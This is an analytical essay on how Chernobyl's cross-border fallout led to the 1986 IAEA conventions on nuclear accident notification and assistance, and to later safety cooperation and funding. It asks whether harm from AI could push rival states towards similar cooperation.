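# Chernobyl's fallout as a source of East–West cooperation on reactor safety, and whether harm from AI could do the same

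## The accident, the fallout and the agreements of 1986

On 26 April 1986, an accident destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. It caused the largest uncontrolled release of radioactive material from any civilian operation, and the wind carried the material over most of Europe, on both sides of the Cold War divide. On 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on nuclear energy, adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union and the United States signed both. One explanation is that the rivals had learned from the fallout that an accident in one country could harm the others, so each had a stake in the others' safety. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar question, because the leading systems come from rival countries, chiefly the United States and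 China, and a failure in one country might do damage in another. The relevance of the nuclear precedent depends on how closely such damage would resemble fallout.

### The explosion and the release

Chernobyl lies in the north of what is now independent Ukraine, about 20 km from the border with Belarus. On the night of the accident, the crew of its fourth reactor were preparing an experiment on recovering energy from the turbine after an unplanned shutdown, and for many hours they had run the reactor in ways its designers had not intended. According to an IAEA report for the Chernobyl Forum, a joint assessment by United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, the reactor's power rose out of control and turned the cooling water to steam, which raised the power further. A steam explosion then destroyed the reactor, and the graphite in its core caught fire and burned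 for days. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, attributes the surge to both improper operation and flaws in the reactor's design in *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011). Two workers died soon afterwards. Another 134 staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness, which killed 28 of them.

Radioactivity is measured in becquerels (Bq), and one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The unit is tiny, so ground contamination is usually given in kilobecquerels (kBq, a thousand becquerels) and the accident's total release in petabecquerels (PBq, a million billion). Most of the public's dose came from two of the released substances, iodine-131 and caesium-137. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, meaning that half of any quantity decays in that time. It reached people mainly through fresh milk and collected in the thyroid gland, especially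 in children. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and stays in soil and food for decades. It behaves chemically like potassium, so it spreads through the whole body. Scientists map the deposition of caesium-137, meaning the amount that has settled on the ground in becquerels per square metre, because it is easy to measure and matters for long-term doses. Most of the iodine had decayed before anyone could take enough samples to map it.

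UNSCEAR estimates that the accident released about 85 PBq of caesium-137 and 1,760 PBq of iodine-131. Atmospheric nuclear weapons tests released 948 PBq of caesium-137 in total, about eleven times as much, but over many years and across the whole globe.

The Soviet Union could not establish the size of the caesium release from its own territory. As the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) recounts, Soviet scientists first estimated the release from air samples and from deposition inside the Soviet Union alone. When they presented the estimate in Vienna in August 1986, other participants suggested that including fallout abroad would make the total significantly higher. UNSCEAR's 1988 report used worldwide measurements to estimate a release of 70 PBq of caesium-137, of which 31 PBq had fallen in the Soviet Union. Later analyses of the debris left in the reactor building gave an independent estimate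 of 85 PBq, plus or minus 26, or between 20 and 40 per cent of all the caesium-137 in the core.

### Where it fell

The reactor released radioactive material over ten days. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that it released 704 PBq of iodine-131 on the first day and 62 PBq on 1 May. The rate then rose to 130 PBq a day on 4 and 5 May as the core heated up, and fell sharply after that. The weather changed several times during the release.

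Radioactive material released in the first hours travelled towards Belarus, Lithuania, Sweden and Finland. The next day's release went to Poland and then south-west. From about midday on 27 April, the wind carried material north-east and east, into the Gomel region of Belarus and the Bryansk region of Russia. It then blew towards Romania and, in the first days of May, across the Black Sea to Turkey. According to the IAEA, the wind had blown in every direction within five days.

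Fallout from the cloud was heaviest where it rained. Large fuel particles dropped out within about 100 km of the plant, but iodine and caesium travelled as gas or on very fine particles, which stayed up until rain washed them down. A district under a shower could therefore receive much more than a nearer one that the cloud crossed in dry weather. Rain on 28 and 29 April produced a patch of contamination on the border of Belarus and Russia, centred 200 km from the reactor, where some villages received 5,000 kBq of caesium-137 per square metre, as much as the ground near the plant. Rain had the same effect on a smaller scale in the West. In the Swedish commune of Gävle, deposition exceeded 185 kBq per square metre over a few square kilometres. The province of Upper Austria averaged 59 kBq per square metre, about three thousand times Portugal's average of 0.02.

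The usual threshold for calling land contaminated is 37 kBq of caesium-137 per square metre, which equals one curie (an older unit) per square kilometre. According to the IAEA, this level was chosen because it was about ten times what weapons tests had left on European soil and because it meant a radiation dose of about 1 millisievert (mSv) to a resident in the first year. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year. UNSCEAR puts the contaminated area inside the Soviet Union at 150,000 square kilometres, with more than five million inhabitants. Another 45,000 square kilometres outside the Soviet Union, roughly a quarter of the total, received between 37 and 200 kBq per square metre. The 10,300 square kilometres with the heaviest contamination, more than about 600 kBq per square metre, were all in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

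The fullest map is the European Commission's *Atlas on the caesium deposition across Europe after the Chernobyl accident*, which draws on measurements from more than thirty European countries. The Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy produced it with institutes in Moscow, Minsk and Kiev. *The atlas of cesium-137 contamination of Europe after the Chernobyl accident* (Izrael, De Cort and colleagues, 1996), by the scientists who compiled the map, puts the caesium-137 deposited in Europe at 80 PBq and divides it by country. The table shows the countries' shares beside the contaminated areas that the IAEA lists.

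| Country | Position in 1986 | Area above 37 kBq/m² (km²) | Share of Europe's deposited caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Soviet Union | 46,500 | 33.5% |
| Russia | Soviet Union | 57,900 | 24% |
| Ukraine | Soviet Union | 41,900 | 20% |
| Sweden | Neutral | 12,000 | 4.4% |
| Finland | Neutral | 11,500 | 4.3% |
| Bulgaria | Warsaw Pact | 4,800 | 2.8% |
| Austria | Neutral | 8,600 | 2.7% |
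| Norway | NATO | 5,200 | 2.3% |
| Romania | Warsaw Pact | None listed | 2.0% |
| Germany | Divided between the two alliances | None listed | 1.1% |

These numbers are uncertain. The IAEA's report gives a smaller European total, 64 PBq (it prints terabecquerels, but its conversion into curies shows that the unit should be petabecquerels), and a larger share for Russia than for Belarus. It also names Romania and Germany among the countries with major contaminated areas, although its list by country includes neither. The share that fell outside the Soviet Union is even less certain. UNSCEAR's 1988 figures imply that it was more than half of the caesium, whereas in later compilations Belarus, Russia and Ukraine account for 71 to 78 per cent of what fell on Europe.

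The worst-hit countries outside the Soviet Union were mostly not its adversaries. Neutral Sweden, Finland, Austria and Switzerland account for about three quarters of the contaminated land abroad. Members of NATO, the American-led alliance, account for about 15 per cent, most of it in Norway. Most of the rest is in Bulgaria, a Soviet ally in the Warsaw Pact. Instruments detected the plume in North America and Japan, but very little of it settled outside Europe, and the United States, the Soviet Union's chief rival, received almost nothing.

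The harm to any one person abroad was small. UNSCEAR estimates that the 500 million people in the rest of Europe received an average of 0.3 mSv from the accident between 1986 and 2005, compared with 9 mSv for the six million residents of the contaminated Soviet areas. Natural sources gave people about 50 mSv over the same years. However, the total dose across the population of the rest of Europe (130,000 person-sieverts) was slightly higher than the total in Belarus, Ukraine and the affected parts of Russia (125,000). People abroad mostly noticed the disruption. Many governments withdrew fresh milk and other foods from sale or changed farming practice, Poland promptly handed out stable iodine to protect thyroids, and caesium in reindeer meat caused lasting trouble for the Sami of northern Scandinavia. Inside the Soviet Union, the authorities moved 115,000 people from their homes in 1986 and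 another 220,000 later.

### The diplomatic calendar

The Soviet authorities did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. The announcement, issued by the state news agency TASS, was only a few sentences long. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), the largest Western industrial democracies, happened to be meeting in Tokyo the following week. On 5 May they issued a statement that pressed the Soviet government for information and called for a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke publicly about Chernobyl in a televised address on 14 May, in which he proposed an international system of early warning and cooperation based on the IAEA.

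In late August, Soviet scientists described the accident to foreign specialists at the Post-Accident Review Meeting in Vienna. UNSCEAR considers the report from that meeting limited but essentially correct. The IAEA's General Conference then met in special session from 24 to 26 September and adopted both conventions on the last day.

The first, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Three consented on the day it opened for signature, and it took effect on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion. The second, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), entered into force on 26 February 1987.

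### What the Early Notification Convention requires

Under Article 1, the convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which as worded includes reactors on ships. It also covers fuel plants, waste facilities, transport, the use of radioisotopes and power sources in space, but it does not list nuclear weapons. The convention sets no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance", so the country with the accident makes the first judgement about whether it must report.

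Under Article 2 that country must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the release affects or may affect, and tell them the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly give them any information that would help them limit the consequences. Under Article 3 states may also report other nuclear accidents, so reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Under Article 4 the IAEA passes the notification on to all parties, its own members and other states at risk, and gives the detailed information to any party or member that asks.

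The details are in Article 5, which reads like a list of what Sweden or Poland would have wanted in the last days of April. The notifying state must give:

- the facility involved, and the known or assumed cause;
- how it expects the accident to develop;
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable;
- current and forecast weather;
- the results of its own environmental monitoring;
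- the protective measures it has taken or plans outside the site;
- how it expects the release to behave over time.

The notifying state must provide only the data "then available" to it, and must update them at suitable intervals. Recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying state supplied it in confidence. Article 6 requires that state to answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, and Article 7 requires every party to name a contact point reachable at all hours.

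Under Article 8, a state with no nuclear activities of its own can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention. The drafters planned for neighbours who would not report, and their remedy was to help the exposed country detect the radiation itself.

The remaining articles are more conventional. States may make bilateral arrangements (Article 9), and the convention does not affect existing agreements (Article 10). If negotiation does not settle a dispute between states within a year, either side may take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins (Article 11). Articles 12 to 17 cover entry into force, provisional application, amendment, withdrawal at a year's notice, the IAEA's role as depositary and the official languages.

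### What the Assistance Convention requires

The second treaty sets out how states can ask for help but gives other states very little duty to provide it. In the Centre for International Law's text of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), Article 1 commits the parties to cooperate with each other and with the IAEA so that help arrives promptly. Under Article 2, a state that needs help may ask any other party or the IAEA, even if the accident happened outside its territory, so a country affected by another's fallout can also ask. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may decline. Parties must also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available.

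Much of the rest protects the host and the helpers from each other, and seems to reflect Cold War worries. The host, the state that asked for help, directs the operation on its territory (Article 3). Both sides must protect confidential information, and the helpers must try to coordinate with the host before they tell the public about their work (Article 6). The host gives foreign personnel immunity from arrest and prosecution for what they do in their duties, and they must obey its laws and stay out of its domestic affairs (Article 8). Under Article 10, the host may not sue the helpers for damage they cause while helping, must take over claims that third parties bring against them, and must compensate them for deaths, injuries and lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct. States may opt out of these immunity and liability rules when they join.

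Article 4 sets up contact points, and Article 5 gives the IAEA tasks such as advising on emergency plans, training and monitoring. Under Article 7, a helper may work free of charge or ask for its costs back, but it must consider factors that include where the accident originated and the needs of developing countries. Under Article 9, other parties should ease the transit of people and equipment. Article 11 lets either side end the assistance after consultation. Article 12 leaves other agreements intact, and Article 13 repeats the dispute procedure of the notification treaty, with the same opt-outs.

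Neither convention sets rules for designing or running a reactor, or requires the country where an accident began to pay for damage abroad. Both apply only once something has gone wrong or is about to. Rules on prevention came only with the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear safety conventions*, aims to commit countries with civil nuclear power plants on land to maintaining a high level of safety.

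### Mutual vulnerability and three properties of a harm

Transboundary harm is damage in one country caused by an activity in another. Mutual vulnerability means that accidents in each country can harm the other, so each gains from the other's safety. Suppose an accident in country A has a yearly probability *p* and would do damage *d* in country B. B's expected yearly loss from A's accidents is then *p* × *d*, so B gains whenever A reduces *p*, even if A is an enemy. The vulnerability is mutual when the same holds with A and B exchanged, though the two countries need not be equally vulnerable.

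In 1986 people saw a Soviet accident do damage abroad. They had to infer that a Western reactor could do the same to the Soviet bloc, but that was not difficult after a week in which the wind had blown in every direction. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that several countries set up national emergency plans out of concern that an accident abroad could affect any country. For the United States, *d* had turned out to be close to zero, so a stake in Soviet reactor safety had to come indirectly, such as through its European allies or the standing of its own nuclear industry.

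Three properties of fallout could create this kind of shared interest, and they are the ones to use when comparing fallout with harm from AI.

The first is that fallout crosses borders. If all the caesium had come down within 100 km of the plant, foreign governments might have felt sympathy or alarm, but they would have had no damage in their own countries to prevent.

Visibility is whether the harmed country can detect the harm without being told by the source. Radiation is visible in this sense because any country with ordinary monitoring equipment can measure it, and Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow announced the accident. When a harm is hard to detect, the harmed country depends on the honesty of the state that caused it, which has an obvious incentive to stay silent.

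Attribution means tracing a harm to the installation, company or state it came from. A harm can be visible before anyone has attributed it. In the first hours in Sweden, staff at a nuclear plant found contamination on workers and at first suspected a Swedish reactor. Calculations of the path the air had taken then pointed to the Soviet Union. Without attribution, a government knows it has been harmed but not whose safety it should try to improve.

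All three are matters of degree, and how well fallout fits them depends on the kind of damage. Caesium in a Swedish field is visible and traceable in a way that a cancer years later is not. According to UNSCEAR, when a disease has known causes besides radiation, nobody can attribute a particular case to the accident with certainty, and science can offer at most a probability. In 1986 the harm governments could see and trace was contamination of land and food, but people most feared illness.

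## The case that shared danger overrode the Cold War divide

People who explain the 1986 treaties by mutual vulnerability often use the slogan that an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere. It appears to come from Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister who was Director General of the IAEA. In *The Prospects of Nuclear Power in View of Chernobyl* (1987), a lecture at Fudan University in Shanghai on 9 September 1987, Blix said that the accident had brought this lesson home. West Germany's anti-nuclear Green party had used a similar phrase the day after Moscow announced the accident, when it hoisted a poster in Bonn that read "Chernobyl ist überall" (Chernobyl is everywhere), according to WTOP's *From the Archives* (2016). Blix himself had used a weaker version in September 1986. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), he told the special session that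 an accident anywhere might affect attitudes to nuclear power everywhere, and that people had long known this. The weaker version is about public opinion, and an accident can harm a country in that way even if no fallout reaches it.

Blix explained that governments had long accepted binding rules for aircraft and ships because these share the same air space and sea lanes, while reactors stay on one state's territory. Governments had exchanged advice on reactor safety because it was useful, but had treated safety as a common concern only where a plant stood near a border. Once they realised that radiation could do damage very far away, he said, they all had a strong interest in high standards everywhere.

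Gorbachev made a similar argument. The Reagan Library's *Chernobyl' Update* (1986), an American embassy cable, lists four proposals from his television address of 14 May, the first of which was an international regime (a set of shared rules and institutions) for the safe development of nuclear energy. His *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, sent to Blix soon afterwards, called safe nuclear power an obligation of all states and asked for stronger national and, "where appropriate", international checks on whether they met it. He sent much the same text to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, in *Message of the General Secretary of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986). The Soviet paper for the September session, the IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime for the Safe Development* (1986), argued that accidents like Chernobyl could affect neighbouring states and that they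 showed how far states depended on one another.

Western leaders used almost the same language. On 5 May the G7 called nuclear safety "an international responsibility" of each country (Reagan Library 1986). Replying to Gorbachev's address, the White House promised his proposals "the most serious consideration", though it complained of unfounded charges against the West (Reagan Library 1986). In September President Reagan wrote to the special session that the accident had shown the "profoundly interdependent nature of our world". West Germany's delegate told the same meeting that no country could solve the problem alone, because borders did not stop radiation.

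Governments say such things readily, so the argument also needs a reason why shared exposure would change what they do.

### Why agreement pays and cheating tempts

Suppose two countries, A and B, both run reactors. An accident in either would do damage worth 100, split equally between the two countries. Each can take precautions that cost 10 and reduce its own chance of an accident from 0.20 to 0.05.

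If A acts alone, it pays 10 to reduce its expected loss by 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, so it ends up 2.5 worse off. B also gains 7.5 but pays nothing. If both act, each pays 10 and gains 15, half from its own precautions and half from the other's, so each ends up 5 better off.

| | B takes precautions | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | A +5, B +5 | A −2.5, B +7.5 |
| **A does nothing** | A +7.5, B −2.5 | A 0, B 0 |

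Whatever B does, A is 2.5 better off doing nothing, and the same holds for B. Without an agreement, both do nothing and each forgoes a gain of 5. Even with one, each would still prefer to do nothing while the other acts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The example doesn't require A and B to like each other. Suppose A is hostile and counts each unit B gains as a loss of *w* units to itself. Mutual precautions are then worth 5 − 5*w* to A, which is positive as long as *w* is below 1, meaning that A cares more about its own gains than about denying gains to B. The temptation to cheat also grows, from 2.5 to 2.5 + 7.5*w*. Hostile countries can still gain from an agreement, but they have more reason to break it and to suspect each other of doing so.

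The prospect of future losses might keep both countries from cheating. Suppose the gains and losses recur every year, and each country stops taking precautions for good once it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats then gains an extra 2.5 once and loses 5 in every later year. If δ is the value today of a benefit of 1 due next year, cheating brings no net gain when 5/(1 − δ) is at least 7.5, which means a δ of at least one third. If cheating can go undetected for two years, δ must be at least 0.58, so both governments have to be more patient when cheating is harder to detect.

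Fallout monitors do not solve this problem, because they detect only accidents, and a badly run reactor may go years without one. Even the careless country in the example has no accident in four years out of five. An agreement on precautions therefore needs someone to look inside the plants. An agreement to report accidents is easier to keep, because the reporting country suffers mainly embarrassment, and a government that hides a large release is likely to be caught, as Moscow was in April 1986. One would therefore expect governments to agree on notification before prevention, as they did.

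The example also depends on how much of the damage falls at home. If the share were two thirds or more, each country would save at least 10 by taking its own precautions and would take them without any agreement. According to the later estimates, more than two thirds of Europe's caesium fell inside the Soviet Union. The example's costs and probabilities are invented, but a government that bears most of the damage from its own accidents has a strong motive to prevent them, so a treaty adds less.

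### The summer and autumn of 1986

On 24 July a Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, blamed the accident on badly prepared experiments with a turbine generator and promised the IAEA a report "hundreds of pages" long, according to the AP's *Experiments Conducted In Turbines Led To Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Soviet experts presented the report at the review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August.

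More than 500 nuclear experts attended the IAEA's review meeting on the accident. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986), a report by a delegate from the British atomic energy authority, describes an audience split between two rooms, one of which followed the proceedings on closed-circuit television. Many television crews filmed Blix's opening speech. Blix assured the delegates that nobody would ask them to endorse any resolutions. The IAEA's staff and its advisory group of safety experts, INSAG, would write a factual report for the agency's governing board the week after. This probably made it easier for the Soviet delegation to be candid, since it did not have to fear a vote of censure at the end of the week. The chairman, Rometsch, wanted the meeting to understand the lessons of the accident, apply the relevant ones at home, and help future collaboration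 on safety.

Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, called the accident a disaster and invited suggestions on decontamination and on making reactors more reliable. He had brought engineers and doctors who had dealt with the emergency. He also said that his country was giving priority to building nuclear plants and could not reach the next stage of its development without them. The Soviet Union therefore needed to persuade people at home and abroad that the technology had a future, which gave it its own reason to be open.

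Western officials were impressed by the Soviet report. According to the IAEA, Blix called it "comprehensive and very frank" at the September session, and the West German delegate thanked Moscow for it. Britain's delegate noted that the Soviet Union had admitted mistakes in design, operation and management when national pride might have led it to hide them. John Herrington, the American energy secretary, found the analysis highly constructive but wanted further answers about design, instruments, training and containment. *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, a Los Angeles Times editorial published during the August meeting, described the meeting as an encouraging sign but questioned whether the IAEA could restrain countries that ran their reactors badly.

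Government experts had already drafted both conventions during four weeks of meetings at the IAEA's headquarters in July and August, ending with texts that everyone accepted. Blix thought it rare for an organisation with worldwide membership to prepare two conventions so fast. East Germany chaired the working group on the Assistance Convention. In September, Canada, for the Western group, and Poland, for the Eastern group, supported the same candidate, from Côte d'Ivoire, for president of the special session.

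More than 50 states signed before the session closed, and about 60 had signed by 11 November. The Soviet Union was among the first, along with NATO members and neutral countries. In the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1986), Denmark speaks for all five Nordic states as signatories. Several governments acted before ratification. The Soviet Union undertook to apply both treaties from signing, East Germany and the Nordic countries also applied them at once, and the United States promised to notify affected states voluntarily in the meantime.

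Some governments promised to report more than the Early Notification Convention requires. The Soviet Union offered to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the convention leaves voluntary, and Britain said it would report accidents at its military installations. Blix told the UN that Moscow had immediately notified the IAEA when one of its nuclear submarines had an accident in the Atlantic that autumn. An accident in the open Atlantic would have been hard to hide for long, but Moscow had been much slower to report Chernobyl in April.

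The two superpowers also resumed direct talks. Their joint committee on the peaceful uses of atomic energy met in August 1986 for the first time in eight years. That is better evidence for the shared-danger account than the signatures, because countries could sign without giving up much. Herrington told the session that the notification treaty would require no change in American policy.

### Which governments wanted more

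If exposure drives cooperation, the most exposed countries should ask for the strictest rules, whichever bloc they belong to. *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) proposes a theory of this kind for pollution. It predicts a government's stance from how vulnerable its country is to the pollution and how much the country would have to spend to reduce its own, called its abatement costs. Countries with high vulnerability and low costs are "pushers", which press for strict rules. Countries with low vulnerability and high costs are "draggers". "Intermediates" are high on both, and "bystanders" are low on both. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the theory on the protection of the ozone layer and on acid rain in Europe, and they offer it as only a partial explanation.

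Austria is the easiest of the nuclear cases. It was one of the worst-hit countries outside the Soviet Union, and its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, so stricter reactor rules would not burden it. Under the theory, that makes it a pusher. At the September session, its foreign minister asked for binding safety standards that IAEA specialists could verify, a say for neighbouring states in plans for new plants, and an agreement on compensation. He hoped that all countries would eventually give up nuclear power.

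Sweden had received even more caesium than Austria, but it also depended heavily on reactors. Nuclear power supplied nearly half its electricity, and no country used more of it per person, according to Resources' *Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*. A referendum in 1980 had nevertheless endorsed closing all twelve reactors by 2010. Sweden's abatement costs depend on how abatement is defined. Closing reactors early would have been expensive, which makes Sweden an intermediate. Opening them to foreign experts cost little, and Sweden had already invited the IAEA to take part in its ten-yearly safety examinations. By that definition Sweden was a pusher, and it acted as one when it joined the other Nordic countries in calling for international criteria for building and running reactors, supporting international verification, and arguing that concern for national sovereignty should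 not hold up safety.

For the Soviet Union both values were high. Chernobyl had contaminated more land there than in any other country, though the danger from foreign reactors remained hypothetical. The government also hoped that nuclear power would supply 30 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, three times the share in 1986. Petrosyants, the chairman of the Soviet state committee on atomic energy, said this was needed because about 70 per cent of the population lived in the European part of the country, while hydroelectric resources lay in the Asian part. The theory predicts that such a state will be an intermediate, and the programme that Moscow submitted in September fits that prediction. Moscow proposed a long list of joint measures, from a data bank on accidents to a new generation of safer reactors, but it wanted states to be "guided by" the IAEA's safety recommendations,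 with experts visiting at a state's own request.

France could be expected to be a "dragger", a country that resists stricter international rules. It had received much less fallout than Sweden or Austria, and its 49 nuclear power stations supplied more than 70 per cent of its electricity. In 1986 it also sold about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity abroad for more than five billion francs. The G7 statement that France joined in Tokyo was as cautious as one would expect, since it made each country fully responsible for the safety of its own installations. But six other governments agreed to the same words, so the statement is weak evidence of France's own position.

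The theory fits these four countries fairly well, though a poor fit would be unlikely with so few cases and such flexible measures of cost. It fits West Germany less well. The country got nearly a third of its electricity from nuclear power, so strict rules could have cost it a great deal, yet it wanted to make the IAEA's recommendations mandatory and have international teams inspect reactors regularly. One application of the theory to air pollution also fit West Germany poorly, classing it as a dragger although it came to support large cuts. A strong Green party and a frightened public may explain more of its behaviour than its costs do.

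NATO members' positions varied widely, as one would expect if interests mattered more than alliances. Britain, for example, considered an international inspectorate impossible because reactors and languages differed and inspectors had to be near the plants. The Soviet Union's allies were more uniform. At the UN in November, East Germany gave the Soviet programme its "full support" and Mongolia called it of great significance. In the East, at least, bloc membership still seems to have shaped what governments said.

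### From invited visits to the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Before Chernobyl, international rules on reactor safety were mostly technical recommendations. The IAEA had about 60 safety standards, which were not binding in themselves, though some countries had written them into national law. In September 1986 Blix suggested that governments consider a few basic mandatory rules, but warned that this would be difficult because reactors differed in type and location. INSAG had recommended a single document setting out basic safety principles, and government experts first discussed binding standards in early November.

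The IAEA also sent outside experts into plants. Its Operational Safety Review Teams, each of 12 to 15 experts, spent several weeks at a plant and then reported to the authorities that had invited them. They examined how the plant was run but not its design. There had been three or four such missions a year. The missions were voluntary, whereas states had accepted a legal duty to admit the agency's inspectors who checked that nuclear material was not being diverted to weapons.

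At the September session, Blix also raised the idea that countries could present their national safety systems in an international forum for others to review, as the industrialised countries of the OECD did with their economic policies. Britain proposed something similar for reactor regulators. In the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, states agreed to report on the safety of their civil reactors and to review one another's reports. Peer review is less demanding for governments than inspection, but it partly remedies the weakness in the worked example, where neither country can see whether the other is taking precautions.

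Reactor operators moved faster than governments, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which companies assess one another's plants. WANO's own history, *Safety is everyone's business*, gives the reason that "an event at one plant impacted every plant", which is close to Blix's slogan. For the operators, however, much of the danger was public opinion. A company in Illinois had no reason to fear Ukrainian fallout, but it could lose its business if another accident turned voters against nuclear power.

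The Peace Palace Library (2016) lists the Convention on Nuclear Safety among the legal instruments that followed Chernobyl, and its ideas date from the summer of 1986. But the convention is weaker evidence that shared danger can overcome a rivalry than the earlier treaties on notification and assistance. Governments took five months to agree on those treaties and eight years to agree on the convention, which deals with prevention. By then, the Soviet Union no longer existed.

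According to a British official's note released by the UK Government, the IAEA sought $2 million a year for safety work after the accident, on top of $6 million, and about 15 new professional posts.

### Paying a neighbour to be safe

In the example above, A and B were equally dangerous to each other. Suppose instead that only A's reactors are unsafe. An accident there would still do 50 of damage in each country, and precautions would still cost A 10 and save it 7.5, so A does not take them. They would also save B 7.5. B cannot offer safer reactors in return, but it can offer money. Any payment between 2.5 and 7.5 would leave both countries better off than if A took no precautions. If B pays 5, each gains 2.5.

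In 1986 West Germany asked the special session to apply the polluter-pays principle. Under this arrangement, the potential victim pays instead. That may be the only deal available when the owner of the dangerous reactor is short of money, as the former communist countries were in the early 1990s. Soviet-designed reactors were still running in countries including Russia, Ukraine, Lithuania and Bulgaria, and fallout from an accident could reach Western Europe.

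The G7 leaders discussed reactor safety in Munich in July 1992. Shortly before the summit, *Siemens G-7 plan* (Nuclear Monitor, 1992), a report in an anti-nuclear group's newsletter, predicted a request for at least 4 billion Deutschmarks ($2.5 billion), and possibly 15 to 20 billion ($9.4–12.5 billion). Its headline named the German engineering company Siemens, which points to another motive for such a plan, since Western firms stood to win the contracts. The leaders did not agree to anything so large. *G7 Meeting in Munich* (Savill, 1992) reported on the last day of the summit that the United States had curbed the plans for a nuclear fund. That fits the theory, because the United States was far from the fallout and had less to gain than its European partners.

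The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) set up the Nuclear Safety Account in 1993 at the G7's request. Its purpose, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 March 1994 on the conclusion of an Agreement*, was to finance short-term safety measures. The European Community gave 20 million ecu (the euro's predecessor), which CORDIS's *ECU 20 million for nuclear safety* called the largest single contribution. According to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*, the fund paid for urgent improvements in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Russia, and from 1995 it also worked in Ukraine, at first on the last reactor still operating at Chernobyl.

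The bank also agreed to provide 76 million ecu, about $100 million, for Russian plants near St Petersburg, on the Kola peninsula and at Novovoronezh, as The Moscow Times' *EBRD Offers Safety Loan* reported. Russia in turn freed the Western companies involved from liability for any nuclear accident. Without that promise, a firm that improved an old reactor might have had to pay for an accident that began in a part it hadn't worked on.

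By April 2011 the Nuclear Safety Account had received €321 million from 17 donors, according to *Chernobyl 25 years on* (2011). That is a small fraction of even the lowest sum under discussion before Munich, though the European Community's technical aid programmes provided further help. The example suggests why the fund stayed small. If four exposed countries share the benefit of 7.5 equally, each gains less than 1.9, so none will pay A the 2.5 it needs on its own. They have to pool their money, and each is tempted to let the others pay for safety, as the reactor owners were before.

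By the same date, 30 donors had paid a larger sum, €864 million, into the separate Chernobyl Shelter Fund, which financed work to make the site of the ruined reactor safe. DevelopmentAid's *Donors approve €30M plan to repair Chornobyl's damaged shield* puts the total for the EBRD's Chernobyl programmes since 1995 at around €2 billion.

Payments of this kind can also backfire. A government that would have repaired its reactors anyway may wait for others to pay, and improvements can keep an old plant running longer. Donors therefore had reason to ask for closures as well as repairs. Three countries pledged to shut down and dismantle their oldest Soviet-designed reactors, and separate funds at the EBRD help them do it. In Nuclear Engineering International's *EBRD looks at a new agenda in Ukraine*, Balthasar Lindauer, the bank's director for nuclear safety, said donors had dealt with the most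 urgent problems, above all at Chernobyl and at first-generation reactors in countries that had joined the European Union. Those countries had more to gain from closing their reactors than from a repair grant, and they were no longer Cold War rivals.

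## The case that fallout was one cause among several and the cooperation was thin

A rival to the shared-danger account treats fallout as one of several causes of the 1986 treaties, rather than the main one. Governments already had most of the text, the Soviet Union had a new leader with his own reasons to seem open, and every country with reactors had an industry to protect. Lawyers add that the treaties oblige states to do very little, so there is less cooperation to explain. If this account is right, another harm that crosses borders might not bring rivals together, because the other causes might be missing.

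### Twenty years of drafts

On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency, asked for two treaties. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), it told the drafters to take account of two sets of guidelines the agency had already issued. The agency had begun discussing emergency assistance in 1958, and in 1963 it signed an assistance agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Its General Conference asked for more such agreements in 1964. Experts drew up model texts, but in 1967 the agency only sent them to governments as guidance. Three of the agency's lawyers write in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) that a multilateral agreement on assistance had come to look unattainable.

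The next attempt followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, in which a reactor core partly melted. Sigvard Eklund, Blix's predecessor, recommended conventions on both notification and assistance. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* reports that the Board rejected this because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States later jointly asked for a group to draft a convention, but the agency again produced guidelines instead, on assistance in January 1984 and on notification a year later. Experts from 19 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and East Germany, wrote the second set. So by 1985, specialists from both blocs had agreed on what a government should tell its neighbours about a nuclear accident.

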